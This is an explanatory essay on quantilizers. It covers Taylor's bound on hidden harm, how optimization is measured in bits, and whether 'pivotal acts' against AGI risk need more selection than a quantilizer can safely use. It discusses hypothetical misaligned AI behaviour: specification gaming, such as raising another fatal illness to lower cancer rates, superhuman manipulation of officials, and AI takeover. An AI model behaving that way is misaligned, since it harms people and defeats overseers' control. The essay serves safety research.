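# Whether transformative outcomes need more optimization than a quantilizer can safely supply

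## How the improbability of an outcome is measured

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI system that picks at random among the best few options in a collection people already have reason to trust, whereas a conventional optimizing program looks for the option that scores highest on its objective. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, introduced the idea in 2015. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, describes the underlying problem: an objective seldom covers everything its designers care about. A program whose only objective is to win money on the stock market does not take into account whether it crashes the market. A system that searches less hard, and mostly among fairly ordinary actions, is less likely to find a harmful shortcut like this.

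A quantilizer that selects less hard also has less chance of finding anything extraordinary. Critics argue that the most important outcomes, such as a major scientific discovery or an act that settles the future of AI, are so rare among ordinary options that a quantilizer would have to select very hard to reach them, and would lose its safety by doing so. Judging that argument requires a way to measure how rare an outcome is, relative to a specified set of options.

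### The base distribution

Suppose a water utility asks a thousand researchers, each working alone, for a one-page proposal for removing salt from seawater at half the present cost, and puts the proposals in a box. Perhaps four hundred suggest some variation on better membranes, a few dozen suggest using waste heat, and a handful contain an idea that occurred to nobody else. Someone who draws a proposal at random will often get one about membranes and only rarely one of the unique ideas. The box is an example of a base distribution, which is a set of options together with the probability of drawing each. Papers on quantilizers write it as γ.

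Strictly speaking, the base distribution is the process that fills the box, which includes the researchers, their training, and their habits of thought. The thousand sheets are only a sample from it, and another thousand researchers would write different pages. An idea that occurs to one researcher in fifty thousand is part of the distribution, even though this box almost certainly lacks it. The dispute over quantilizers is mostly about ideas this rare, which a sample of ordinary size will not contain.

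In Taylor's scheme, γ might consist of the actions a human could take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. One can trust such a distribution without trusting every option in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a treatment of the theory of AI agents, compares it to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is still very likely safe. Similarly, one of the thousand proposals may describe a cheap process that would poison the coast, but a single random draw would pick it only one time in a thousand.

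The same work discusses where trusted distributions would come from, since nobody can list everything a human might do and the probability of each action. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn (2022) suggested using human writing to train a generative model, a program that learns to produce new samples like its training data. The user would prompt it with a description of a good person who wants to accomplish the task, then treat the output as a draw from γ. One weakness, which Jermyn noted, is that the prompt also fits a person who only believes himself to be good.

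### Bits of optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, supplied the usual unit of measurement in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure needs two things: an ordering of the possible outcomes from worse to better, and a probability for each outcome in the absence of any optimization. Take the outcome that actually came about and add up the probability of every outcome that ranks at least as high. The sum is the chance of doing this well by luck. The base-2 logarithm of one over that chance gives the optimization power in bits:

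bits = log2(1 / chance of doing at least this well by luck)

A panel of engineers might rank the thousand seawater proposals from worst to best. A random draw has a 1 in 100 chance of picking one of the top ten, so the tenth-best proposal has log2(100), or about 6.6 bits. The best has about 10 bits.

Yudkowsky took the logarithm because the raw numbers soon become unwieldy. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) describes each bit as halving the remaining probability, so an outcome at the 50th percentile has one bit and one at the 75th has two. The bits of independent events can be added together. If a proposal depends on two unrelated insights, each of which comes to one researcher in a thousand, its probability is one in a million and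 it has about 20 bits, 10 from each insight.

The same arithmetic describes an act of selection. Keeping only the best fraction q of a distribution takes log2(1/q) bits:

| Fraction kept (q) | Options kept out of a million | Bits of optimization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/10 | 100,000 | about 3.3 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | about 10 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1 | about 20 |

Measuring improbability in bits makes hard selection look milder than it is, because doubling the count from 10 bits to 20 means picking one option out of a group about a thousand times as large.

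### Between imitation and maximization

A quantilizer uses such a ranking to choose an option. It orders the options in the base distribution γ by its objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, with probability proportional to its probability under γ. With the box of proposals and q = 1/100, the panel would set aside the ten best and draw one of them at random.

Ryan Carey (2019) pointed out in *When to use quantilization* that the two ends of the scale are familiar designs. At q = 1 the system discards nothing and imitates whoever supplied the base distribution. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer keeps only the top-scoring option and becomes a maximizer. MIRI describes everything in between as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, in which the objective favors useful and possibly novel actions and γ keeps the system close to the sort of thing people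 do.

The compromise is attractive because Taylor proved that, for any kind of harm, the expected harm from a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from a single draw from the base distribution. The theorem covers harms that nobody thought to write into the objective, which are the ones that worried her. A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth is at most ten times as harmful, on average, as the people it draws on, and one that keeps the top hundredth is at most a hundred times as harmful. The true figures may be well below these limits.

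The LessWrong forum's entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as a theoretical tool more than a design anyone could readily build. Jermyn discusses a crude way to approximate one, which is to draw many samples from a generative model and return the best. The best of a thousand samples corresponds roughly to q = 1/1,000. Each extra bit of optimization doubles the number of samples, so 10 bits takes about a thousand draws and 20 bits about a million. Jermyn thought the gain was small for the number of samples required, and doubted that the method could compete with training a larger model for longer.

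### One page and a class of pages

An estimate of how improbable a good proposal is can be wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude if it confuses two probabilities, one of which is always tiny.

The first is the probability of one exact page. Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of an English text from the letters before it, and estimated from their guesses that each further letter carries between 0.6 and 1.0 bits. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) recounts this work. A page of 3,000 characters would then carry between 1,800 and 3,000 bits, so the chance that a writer of English produces exactly that page is roughly between one in 10^540 and one in 10^900.

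Language models allow a more direct measurement. They give a probability for each next fragment of a text, and the improbability of the whole text, in bits, is the sum of the improbabilities of its fragments. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran four models on a large sample of web pages, and one of the four on Wikipedia articles and poems as well. On the web pages, with 100 characters of preceding text, the models' figures fell within Shannon's range. With more context, the number of bits per character kept falling, out to about 10,000 characters. On one interpretation, in which the model gradually identifies the kind of text, the remaining uncertainty is under half a bit per character. That would make the page much less improbable, but at half a bit per character it would still come to 1,500 bits, or one in 10^450.

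No quantilizer could select that hard and keep a meaningful guarantee. None needs to, because a sheet's improbability has almost nothing to do with its quality. Every sheet in the box is about this improbable, including the worthless ones, yet a researcher wrote each of them in an afternoon.

The second probability is that of drawing any page that solves the problem. Suppose three of the thousand researchers hit on a process that works. Even if their proposals don't share a single sentence, the chance of drawing a working one is 3 in 1,000, which is 8.4 bits. The other 1,490 or so bits come from choices that make no difference to the salt, such as the order of the paragraphs, whether to write "cheap" or "inexpensive", and which reference comes first. Working ideas can be written down in astronomically many ways, and the tiny probabilities of all those pages add up to 3 in 1,000.

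An outcome's improbability depends on how broadly the outcome is defined. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of one in 2^30, or about one in a billion, which is 30 bits of improbability. Getting at least 20 heads happens about one time in twenty, which is only 4.3 bits. Yudkowsky made a similar observation about chess in an earlier post, *Optimization* (2008). Someone playing against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could predict quite confidently that it would win but would have little hope of predicting the final position. The win is easier to predict because it includes many possible final positions.

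The class therefore has to be neither too narrow nor too broad. A chemist is far less likely to write down the formula of one particular drug than the formula of some drug that treats the disease, so counting only that drug overstates the improbability of finding a treatment. Many more pages sound like a solution than contain one, so counting all of them understates the improbability of a solution. People may also be tempted to define the class after seeing the result. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know, after 30 coin flips give a random-looking string, that no mind wanted exactly that string. He answers that a supposed preference must predict something beforehand to be justified.

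How hard a quantilizer must select depends on the probability of the whole class of successful outcomes. Call this probability p, and suppose that it is 1/1,000 and that the objective ranks every success above every failure. With q = 1/10, the quantilizer draws from the top tenth of the distribution, which contains all the successes, so it succeeds one time in a hundred. With q = 1/100 it succeeds one time in ten, and it succeeds every time only when q is 1/1,000 or less. In general, the chance of success is p/q as long as q is at least p. If the objective sometimes ranks failures above successes, even q = p may not be selective enough.

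### Improbable compared with what

Both probabilities depend on the base distribution, and the choice of distribution can matter more than everything else. If the 3,000 characters came from a machine striking the 26 letters and the space bar at random, one exact page would have about 14,000 bits of improbability instead of 1,500 to 3,000. Replacing random typing with people who write English removes more than 11,000 bits without any selection. Replacing people in general with researchers who work on desalination makes a working proposal even more likely.

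Critics of Yudkowsky's measure object that it depends on what counts as a random try. The LessWrong post *How to measure optimisation power* raises this question about the standard illustration, a solution so good that it would take a million random tries to match. In the comments under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such measures, one reader notes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and that specifying the "default" distribution is more or less the entire problem. Yudkowsky had allowed for this in part. He defined the quantity relative to a prior measure, and remarked that a solution that looks obvious to a human may be very hard for a chimpanzee to find.

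This may well be a problem for the measure as a general theory of optimization. It is a smaller problem for quantilizers, because Taylor's theorem compares the quantilizer with one particular distribution, the trusted distribution γ, so the relevant improbability is the one under γ. Whether a quantilizer could find a cure for a disease depends on how often the people, or the model of people, behind γ would propose one, however unlikely a cure may be among random arrangements of atoms.

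Each halving of q also doubles the theorem's upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a single draw from γ causes a catastrophe one time in a billion. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 then causes one at most one time in a million, and with q = 1/1,000,000 at most one time in a thousand. If the wanted outcome also occurs only once in a billion draws, selecting hard enough to get it reliably raises the bound to 1, and the theorem no longer rules anything out. *Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, while the risk rises, until a failure that may be sudden. Writing in 2019, Carey hoped that some tasks large enough to be "pivotal" for the future of AI would prove within a quantilizer's reach, but considered the question open. The answer depends on how small p is for the outcomes people care about, and on whether a quantilizer that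 selects that hard has any safety left.

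## The argument that the needed outcomes are too improbable

The claim that a quantilizer will fall short of what people most want from advanced AI rests on four premises:

1. The goal is a transformative outcome, such as a major scientific discovery or an act that stops anyone from building an AI that destroys the world.
2. The success probability p of such an outcome is tiny under any base distribution human-like enough to trust.
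3. A quantilizer makes the outcome likely only if it keeps a fraction q about as small as p, which takes about log2(1/p) bits of optimization.
4. At that q, the upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, c/q, is so high that the safety guarantee is void.

If all four hold, a quantilizer with a useful guarantee will almost never produce the outcome. One that produces it reliably may still be safe, but it has no such guarantee.

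The premises need different kinds of evidence. Whether the world needs a single decisive act depends on politics and on how fast rival developers catch up, and some writers deny that it does. Researchers can estimate p by drawing thousands of samples from a language model and counting the successes, or by going through the history of science and asking how surprising each step was at the time. The step from p to bits is arithmetic and holds as long as the objective ranks every success above every failure. Experiments with faulty objectives can show how often that condition fails. The claim that the guarantee is void depends on Taylor's theorem and on the value of c, which is at least as hard to estimate as p.

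A tiny p does not by itself make the guarantee useless. The limit reaches 1 when p, q and c are all one in a billion, but if c were one in a trillion, the same quantilizer would have a limit of one in a thousand. The risk depends on how much likelier success is than catastrophe in a single draw from the base distribution. Milder selection that keeps a fraction a thousand times larger makes each run a thousand times safer but also a thousand times less likely to succeed, so repeating the run until it succeeds carries about the same total risk.

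### Improbable given the status quo

*Mild optimization*, a page from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a short version of the worry. A mildly optimizing system asked for a pink car paints one car pink and stops, instead of covering galaxies with pink cars to make success slightly more certain. Quantilization is one proposed way to produce this behavior. A quantilizer would need hardly any selection for this task, because people paint cars all the time.

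According to the page, a quantilizer acts as though an adversary could make some outcomes as bad as it likes, provided the average harm if the AI does nothing stays within a limit. Suppose the limit is one unit of harm. The adversary can then attach at most 10 units to a 1-in-10 outcome, but a million units to a one-in-a-million outcome. A system that aims straight for the rare outcome risks the full million, while one that picks at random from the top tenth of outcomes risks at most 10 units on average, wherever the adversary puts the harm. A quantilizer therefore avoids narrowing the future down too far, even toward something very good. If good long-run outcomes are very improbable given the status quo, its policies seem likely to fall short of them.

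The baseline here is what would happen if the AI did nothing, which can differ a lot from what people would propose. For example, a flood barrier that no government plans to build is very improbable if the AI does nothing, but many engineers would suggest one if a city asked them for protection. Premise 2 is about what people would propose, so the page only partly supports it.

Jermyn applied the point to human actions in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. A quantilizer that draws a single sample does what a random good person would do. It is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are improbable under the base distribution. But they need not be equally improbable, since chemists solve at least the ordinary problems of quantum chemistry every week and nobody has ever taken over the world. The gap between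 p and c may therefore be wide enough here to allow a good deal of selection.

Carey took a stricter view of language models in a forum comment, *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021). He wrote that a model continuing a prompt with human-like text resembles a quantilizer with q equal to the likelihood that a human would write that prompt, which makes q very low and the guarantee very weak. By Shannon's lowest estimate, 0.6 bits per character, a 100-character prompt has about 60 bits, so q is about one in 10^18. By this reasoning, the guarantee is void for even a sentence or two typed into a chatbot. Very little chatbot use ends in disaster, so a void guarantee is weak evidence of danger.

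### Pivotal acts

The most demanding version of premise 1 comes from Yudkowsky, who holds that survival requires a "pivotal act". He explained the idea in a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. In the best case they discussed, only a few developers would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, for between three months and two years. Then too many would have it, and somebody would scale it up until it destroyed the world. Yudkowsky therefore argued that one of the early developers must use its AGI to prevent this. He added that if the act did not require superintelligence, people could do it now, and that as far as he could tell, there was no such act that people could do. In effect, he was claiming that p is close to zero under a base distribution of human actions.

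His example of a pivotal act is to build self-replicating nanosystems, microscopic machines that copy themselves in the open air, and to use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips that run most advanced AI. He does not plan to do this, but uses the example to indicate how much power a pivotal act takes and how far it lies outside what politicians would consider. The machines would have to work in the complicated conditions of the open world, so making the AI behind them safe would take enormous work. He said he had an easier act in mind but did not name it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects AGI to kill everyone, he calls melting the GPUs a mild overestimate of the power required.

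Yudkowsky also writes in the list that "there are no pivotal weak acts." Such an act would be something an AI could do while too weak to be dangerous, that would stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and that people cannot already do without AI. In his example, a sponge is very safe, but building one does not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world in six months. The rivals are about as capable as the developers who want to stop them, and they do not want to be stopped. If the developers cannot solve the problem themselves, they must turn to a system that works out things they were not close to working out.

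He does not offer this as a proof. He says that nothing on his list is impossible in principle, and that people could manage it with a century and unlimited retries. His claim about weak acts rests partly on his account of the rivalry and partly on the fact that people who have looked for such an act have not found one.

His standard of safety is surprisingly low. He would accept a powerful AGI that carries out a pivotal task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. For a quantilizer with q equal to p, the theorem guarantees this whenever a single draw from the base distribution is more than twice as likely to succeed as to cause such a catastrophe. The argument doesn't rule out a pivotal act that meets this ratio, however small p is. It succeeds if the human plans powerful enough to work are about as rare as the plans that would kill a billion people.

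Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect useful and lethal abilities to go together. He says nobody can build a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones, and that an AI that can design GPU-melting machines is already working at a dangerous level in a dangerous domain. But c depends on what people do with an ability as well as on whether they have it. Chemists know how to make poisons but very seldom poison anyone, so a base distribution of trustworthy chemists could have a high p for useful compounds and a low c. This is more reassuring about malice than about accidents, because even well-meaning engineers who released self-replicating machines for the first time might make a fatal mistake, and nobody knows how often.

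Yudkowsky also conceded to Ngo that an AI might produce some improbable results safely. He imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory that he took to be only mildly out of human reach. An AI might then save the world by memorizing many shallow proof patterns and searching widely. He was not sure this would work, but it was consistent with his model of intelligence, even though human mathematicians would very rarely write down such a proof. In his view the danger comes from searching for plans, which some improbable results may not require. But he disputes that anything this narrow would be pivotal in the real world.

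### The dilemma in the 2025 book and its supplement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, brought their case to a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that if superhuman AI is built, people will by default lose control of it. The book's online supplement examines proposals for safe uses of powerful AI one at a time.

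In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall a suggestion from senior figures in AI that a system with strong rhetorical skills could, just by talking, persuade politicians worldwide to ban dangerous AI development. They answer that if good arguments are enough to persuade world leaders, people can present those arguments today. If the task takes superhuman persuasion, they argue, the AI must predict its listeners' reactions in detail and steer them toward "a small and hard-to-reach outcome", and an AI that can do this is too capable to be harmless.

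This argument leaves out moderately improbable outcomes. Suppose one honest briefing in 10,000 would win over a skeptical minister. No staff will write 10,000 briefings, so people alone would probably miss it. A quantilizer could find it with about 13 bits of optimization, provided its objective could be used to identify the right briefing without trying the others on the minister. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that no pivotal act falls in this range, but the choice they present between ordinary argument and superhuman manipulation does not show that.

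Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger case against an AI that only outputs mathematical proofs for a program to check. They ask which theorem, once proved, would keep the next AI from acquiring a biology laboratory and ruining the future. Some people answer that a worldwide regime should forbid every other kind of AI, but then the regime would provide the protection, not the proofs. Others expect someone to think of a suitable theorem eventually. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a shell game, because people assume a narrow AI when they discuss safety and an unrestricted one when they discuss usefulness. Defenders of quantilizers could make the same mistake by estimating p for "a useful paper on AI safety" and the benefit for "a solution to AI safety".

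Handing the alignment problem to an AI raises a difficulty for premise 3. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could not tell right solutions from wrong ones. Developers could have the AI keep producing ideas until one is too complicated for them to find a flaw in, but the flaw would still be there. If a thousand wrong solutions look as convincing as each right one, a quantilizer picks a right one about one time in a thousand, however small q is. The figure of log2(1/p) bits is therefore a minimum, and for problems whose solutions people cannot judge, even unlimited selection may not be enough.

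### Per page, per career, per decade

How small p is depends on what counts as one draw. Take an invented field of 2,000 researchers, each of whom writes 500 pages of ideas a year, and suppose that the field averages one breakthrough of a certain kind per decade. Suppose also that the breakthrough fits on one page and that each page has the same small chance of containing it, whatever the other pages contain. The field writes 10 million pages in a decade, so p is one in 10 million per page. The figures for longer draws follow from that:

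| One draw | Pages in it | Success probability (p) | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One page | 1 | 1 in 10 million | 23.3 |
| One researcher's 40-year career | 20,000 | 1 in 500 | 9.0 |
| One decade of the whole field | 10 million | 63 in 100 | 0.7 |

(The last probability is below 1 because some decades bring two breakthroughs and others none.)

The same discovery can be a 23-bit event or a 1-bit event depending on the unit over which its probability is measured, so premise 2 has no definite meaning unless it specifies the unit. If the unit is large enough, the premise is false for many transformative outcomes. Humanity eradicated smallpox and built nuclear weapons within one century, with no selection beyond what people did anyway.

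Drawing larger units of work does not reduce the number of pages a quantilizer must generate to get the breakthrough. A quantilizer that draws whole decades of work hardly needs to select, but each draw contains 10 million pages, about as many as a quantilizer working page by page must generate to find its one good page.

The choice of unit also changes c. Suppose one page in a trillion leads to a catastrophe. A quantilizer that keeps one page in 10 million raises the limit on the probability of catastrophe to one in 100,000. A whole decade of the field's work has about a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe to begin with, and the slight selection that remains raises the limit only to about one in 60,000. If p and c both grow in proportion to the number of pages, the choice of unit nearly cancels out. A tiny p per paragraph therefore proves nothing about the guarantee unless c is also given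 per paragraph.

In reality p and c probably do not grow in proportion. Researchers build on one another's pages, so a decade of connected work may produce far more than the same number of separate pages. Some catastrophes also take years of coordinated work, so no single page could cause them. But colleagues catch many errors over a decade, whereas a quantilizer that picks one page relies on its objective to catch them. Whether long draws are safer than short ones depends on which of these effects is larger, and the invented field cannot show which is.

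### A base distribution with almost nothing in it

These figures all assume that the base distribution contains a variety of options, but a very accurate model of one person may contain almost no variety. Suppose a model of a particular engineer predicts with 99 percent confidence that she will respond to a request for a desalination process by suggesting better membranes. A quantilizer with q = 1/10 samples from the top tenth of this distribution, as ranked by its objective. Even if the objective ranks membranes below everything else, the other suggestions make up only 1 percent of the distribution, so the quantilizer still suggests membranes nine times out of ten.

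The quantilizer drops membranes altogether only at q = 1/100, or 6.6 bits of selection. If the model is imperfect, the remaining 1 percent may reflect the model's errors more than anything the engineer would do, and nobody has a reason to trust those errors. The better the model predicts her, the more selection the quantilizer uses to get past her usual answer before it can look for a good one.

One possible reply is to vary the starting conditions. The model could predict what she would do if she saw the options in a different order, if the room were slightly warmer, or if she had just thought of some random words. The spread of her predicted answers would then serve as the base distribution. The rationale is that people often fail to choose a plan only because they didn't think of it. The method works badly when the changed condition affects the right answer, as when a warmer room changes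 whether she should wear a jacket. It also adds only ideas that she could have had.

Models trained on many people's writing have more varied outputs, but more context can reduce that variety. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a language model to an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar individually, rather than an average drunk. The more a text reveals about its writer, the closer the model comes to the case of the single engineer.

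Text also records more than its writers' thoughts. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that internet text includes the results sections of scientific papers, and news stories about events that perhaps no human could have predicted. New results are common in published papers because the researchers ran the experiments. A model that has run none has to guess, so its chance of writing down a new and true result may be far lower than the rate at which such results appear in its training data. If so, estimating p from the published record would overstate it.

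### Nobody has measured p for a pivotal act

Thought experiments can show that a proposal is inconsistent, as with the theorem that nobody can name, or that a particular act, such as melting the GPUs, needs abilities that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But a review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the central thesis of the 2025 book unproven. According to the review, the thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman AI. The last question affects whether the world needs a pivotal act.

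Thought experiments also cannot establish how small p is. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that algae are already solar-powered factories that copy themselves in less than a day. This is good evidence that self-replicating machines are physically possible, but it does not show how often an engineer would propose a workable design for a new one.

The same page has an example of how improbabilities multiply. If five genes each occur in 10 percent of a population, independently of one another, all five occur together in one organism in 100,000, which is 16.6 bits of improbability. If none of the five helps without the others, evolution has almost no chance of assembling them. A nanosystem might likewise need many new ideas at once. If it needs twenty, and each occurs to one engineer in ten, the design has about 66 bits. If each occurs to one in two, it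 has 20. Nobody knows how many ideas a nanosystem would need, how common each is, or whether engineers could find and test them one at a time.

The other evidence is that nobody has found a pivotal act that people could carry out without AI. Suppose 3,000 people have seriously looked for one and failed, and treat each search as an independent draw from the base distribution. Then p, the chance that a draw succeeds, is probably below about one in a thousand (at 95 percent confidence), so the act needs at least 10 bits of optimization. Showing in the same way that it needs at least 40 bits would take more than three trillion failures.

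## What quantilizer theory proves and how much selection it permits

The failed search for a pivotal act suggests a minimum number of bits of optimization that such an act would need. Taylor's quantilizer theorem leads to a maximum number of bits that a quantilizer can use before its guarantee runs out. The short proof shows where this maximum comes from and what it depends on.

### Why expected harm rises at most 1/q-fold

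The actions a quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q under the base distribution. Their probabilities must now add up to 1 instead, so the quantilizer multiplies each of them by 1/q. Discarded actions drop to zero. If the action at the cutoff is too probable to fit in whole, it gets only the probability left over, which is less than 1/q times what it had. Write γ(a) for the probability of an action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Then, for every action,

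Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates and extends Taylor's results and proves this inequality. In the box of a thousand seawater proposals, with q = 1/100, the probability of each of the ten kept proposals rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, and that of the other 990 falls to zero. For the engineer who suggests membranes 99 percent of the time, with q = 1/10, membranes are at the cutoff and their probability falls to 90 percent, while each of her rarer suggestions becomes ten times as likely.

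The rest of the proof bounds harm. Let h(a) be the hidden harm of an action, meaning harm that the objective does not measure, and suppose it is never negative. An action drawn from the base distribution has an average hidden harm k, the sum of γ(a) × h(a) over all actions. The quantilizer's average is the sum of Q(a) × h(a). Since no Q(a) is larger than γ(a)/q, that sum is at most k/q.

If the hidden cost h(a) is the probability that action a causes a catastrophe, then its average over the base distribution is the probability c that an action drawn from that distribution causes one. The quantilizer's catastrophe probability is then at most c/q.

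The proven limit is the same for any objective, even one that ranks the worst plans highest. MIRI gives the example of an AI that lowers the cancer rate by making some other fatal illness more common. If doctors would propose this once in ten million tries, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 would propose it at most once in 10,000, even if its objective gave the plan the highest score.

MIRI applies the same reasoning to the old objection that an agent content with a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if such delegation is rare in the base distribution. But engineers now delegate work to AI systems every day, so a base distribution of their actions would offer less protection against this than it would have in 2015.

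### Why no other method has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a particular sense. Suppose designers know only that the average hidden cost of a draw from the base distribution is at most k, but not which actions carry it. Consider an agent that imitates people 99 percent of the time and takes the highest-scoring action the other 1 percent. If people would take that action one time in a million, the agent takes it about 10,000 times as often. In the worst case, that action has a hidden cost of a million times k and every other action has none. The average under the base distribution is still k, but the agent's average is about 10,000k.

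The adversary can do this to any agent, so an agent whose largest density ratio is t can have a hidden cost as high as t × k. Designers who want a guarantee of k/q must therefore keep every density ratio at or below 1/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under that cap by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

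Other ways of staying close to the base distribution can look similar to quantilization but lack its guarantee. Carey points out that an agent maximizing a weighted sum of its objective and an imitation score tends to settle on one action. When the possible actions form a continuum, any single action has a base probability of zero, so there is no limit on how large the agent's loss can be.

*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of penalties for departing from a base distribution γ. One penalizes the average logarithm of the density ratio, and the best agent under it multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's score. Suppose an action has a probability of one in a billion under γ, and a flaw in the objective makes its factor 10 trillion times as large as that of every other action. The agent takes that action 99.99 percent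 of the time. At one extreme of the family, the penalty applies to the logarithm of the largest density ratio, and the best agent is a quantilizer. With q = 1/1,000, it takes that action at most one time in a million.

Quantilizers have the best guarantee only for designers who must plan for the worst possible placement of harm among the proposals. Designers who know something about where the harm lies can do better, for instance by excluding every proposal to release a living organism before ranking the rest.

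### The selection budget

Let ε be the probability of catastrophe that designers will tolerate. The theorem guarantees this level only if c/q is at most ε, so q must be at least c/ε. Since bits are log2(1/q), the most selection they can use is

permitted bits = log2(ε/c)

If c is one in a billion and ε is 1 percent, then ε/c is 10 million and the budget is about 23 bits.

| Catastrophe probability per draw (c) | Budget if ε = 1% | Budget if ε = 0.01% |
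| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 13.3 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 1 in a billion | 23.3 bits | 16.6 bits |
| 1 in a trillion | 33.2 bits | 26.6 bits |
| 1 in a quadrillion | 43.2 bits | 36.5 bits |

Making the base distribution a thousand times safer adds only 10 bits to the budget, and so does tolerating a thousand times more risk.

If a task has a success probability p of 2^-20, about one in a million, a quantilizer succeeds reliably at q = p, provided its objective ranks every success above every failure. With c at one in a billion, the probability of catastrophe is at most c/p, or about 0.1 percent, and the task uses three bits less than the budget allows. A task with p = 2^-40 needs a q of about one in a trillion. The limit is then about 1,100, which is meaningless because no probability can exceed 1. A quantilizer that stayed within its 23 bits would complete this second task about once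 in 110,000 runs.

The number of bits alone does not decide whether a task is within reach:

| Bits the task needs | p | c | Limit on the probability of catastrophe (c/p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 0.1% |
| 40 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | none |
| 40 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a quadrillion | 0.1% |

The guarantee depends on the ratio c/p, so a 10-bit task can have a far weaker guarantee than a 40-bit task. Critics therefore need to estimate c as well as p.

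The ratio also determines whether selection is worthwhile. If a success is worth V and a catastrophe does harm H, in the same units, then as long as q is at least p, the expected gain is pV/q and the expected harm is at most cH/q. The worst-case expected value is therefore (pV − cH)/q. Selecting harder, which means lowering q, multiplies this value but can't change its sign. If pV is larger than cH, designers should select all the way to q = p. If it is smaller, every extra bit of selection makes the worst case worse, and they would do better not to run the system.

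In the 20-bit example, p is about 950 times c, so the worst case has a positive value only if a catastrophe is less than about 950 times as bad as a success is good. A 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe may be worth taking for a pivotal act that prevents a more likely disaster, but it would be reckless for a slightly cheaper way to make fresh water.

### The worst case and the likely case

The true risk can be far lower than c/p. When q = p and the ranking is perfect, the quantilizer draws at random from the successes, so its probability of catastrophe is the share of successes that are also catastrophes.

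Suppose a draw has a probability p of success of one in a million and a probability c of catastrophe of one in a billion. A billion draws then contain about a thousand successes and one catastrophe. If every catastrophe is also a success, the true risk is one in a thousand, which equals the theorem's limit. If catastrophes are independent of success, the risk is one in a billion, the same as for a single draw. If catastrophes are fifty times as common among successes as among all draws, the risk is one in 20 million. The 40-bit task for which the theorem sets no limit could also have a true risk of one in a billion.

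Yudkowsky argues that useful and lethal abilities go together. In these terms, he is claiming that catastrophes are much more common among successes than among failures. If the objective ranks some failures above successes, the risk is the share of catastrophes among whatever it ranks highest, and a faulty objective may favor catastrophes.

Designers could in principle measure the share directly. If they examined 300 successful plans and found no catastrophic one, they could be 95 percent confident that the risk was below about 1 percent. At p = 2^-20, finding 300 successes takes about 315 million draws. Establishing the same limit by measuring c takes about as many draws, because c would have to be below roughly one in 100 million, but the designers would have to check all 315 million plans for catastrophes instead of 300. Both methods assume that the checkers can recognize a catastrophic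 plan without carrying it out, which is doubtful for the most useful plans.

### Hidden benefits

The proof assumed that hidden costs are never negative. A negative hidden cost is a good effect that the objective doesn't measure. Suppose half the actions in a base distribution do 100 units of hidden harm each and the other half do 100 units of hidden good. The average hidden cost is zero, so the bound, 1/q times the average, is also zero. Yet a quantilizer with q = 1/2 whose objective favors the harmful half will do 100 units of harm every time, because it never picks the good actions that offset the harm in the base distribution.

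Carey extends the theorem to cover hidden benefits of at most B. The quantilizer's average hidden cost is then at most (k + (1 − q)B)/q. With k = 1 and q = 1/100, this bound is 100 when there are no hidden benefits, 199 when B is 1, and 10,000 when B is 100. The bound keeps rising with B, so there is no guarantee if hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large.

He then asks which design has the best guarantee when designers know different things about the hidden effects:

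| What designers know | Design with the best guarantee |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden benefits have a ceiling, hidden costs may not | Quantilizer |
| Hidden costs have a ceiling, hidden benefits may not | Maximizer or imitator, whichever has the better figure |
| Neither has a ceiling | Imitator |

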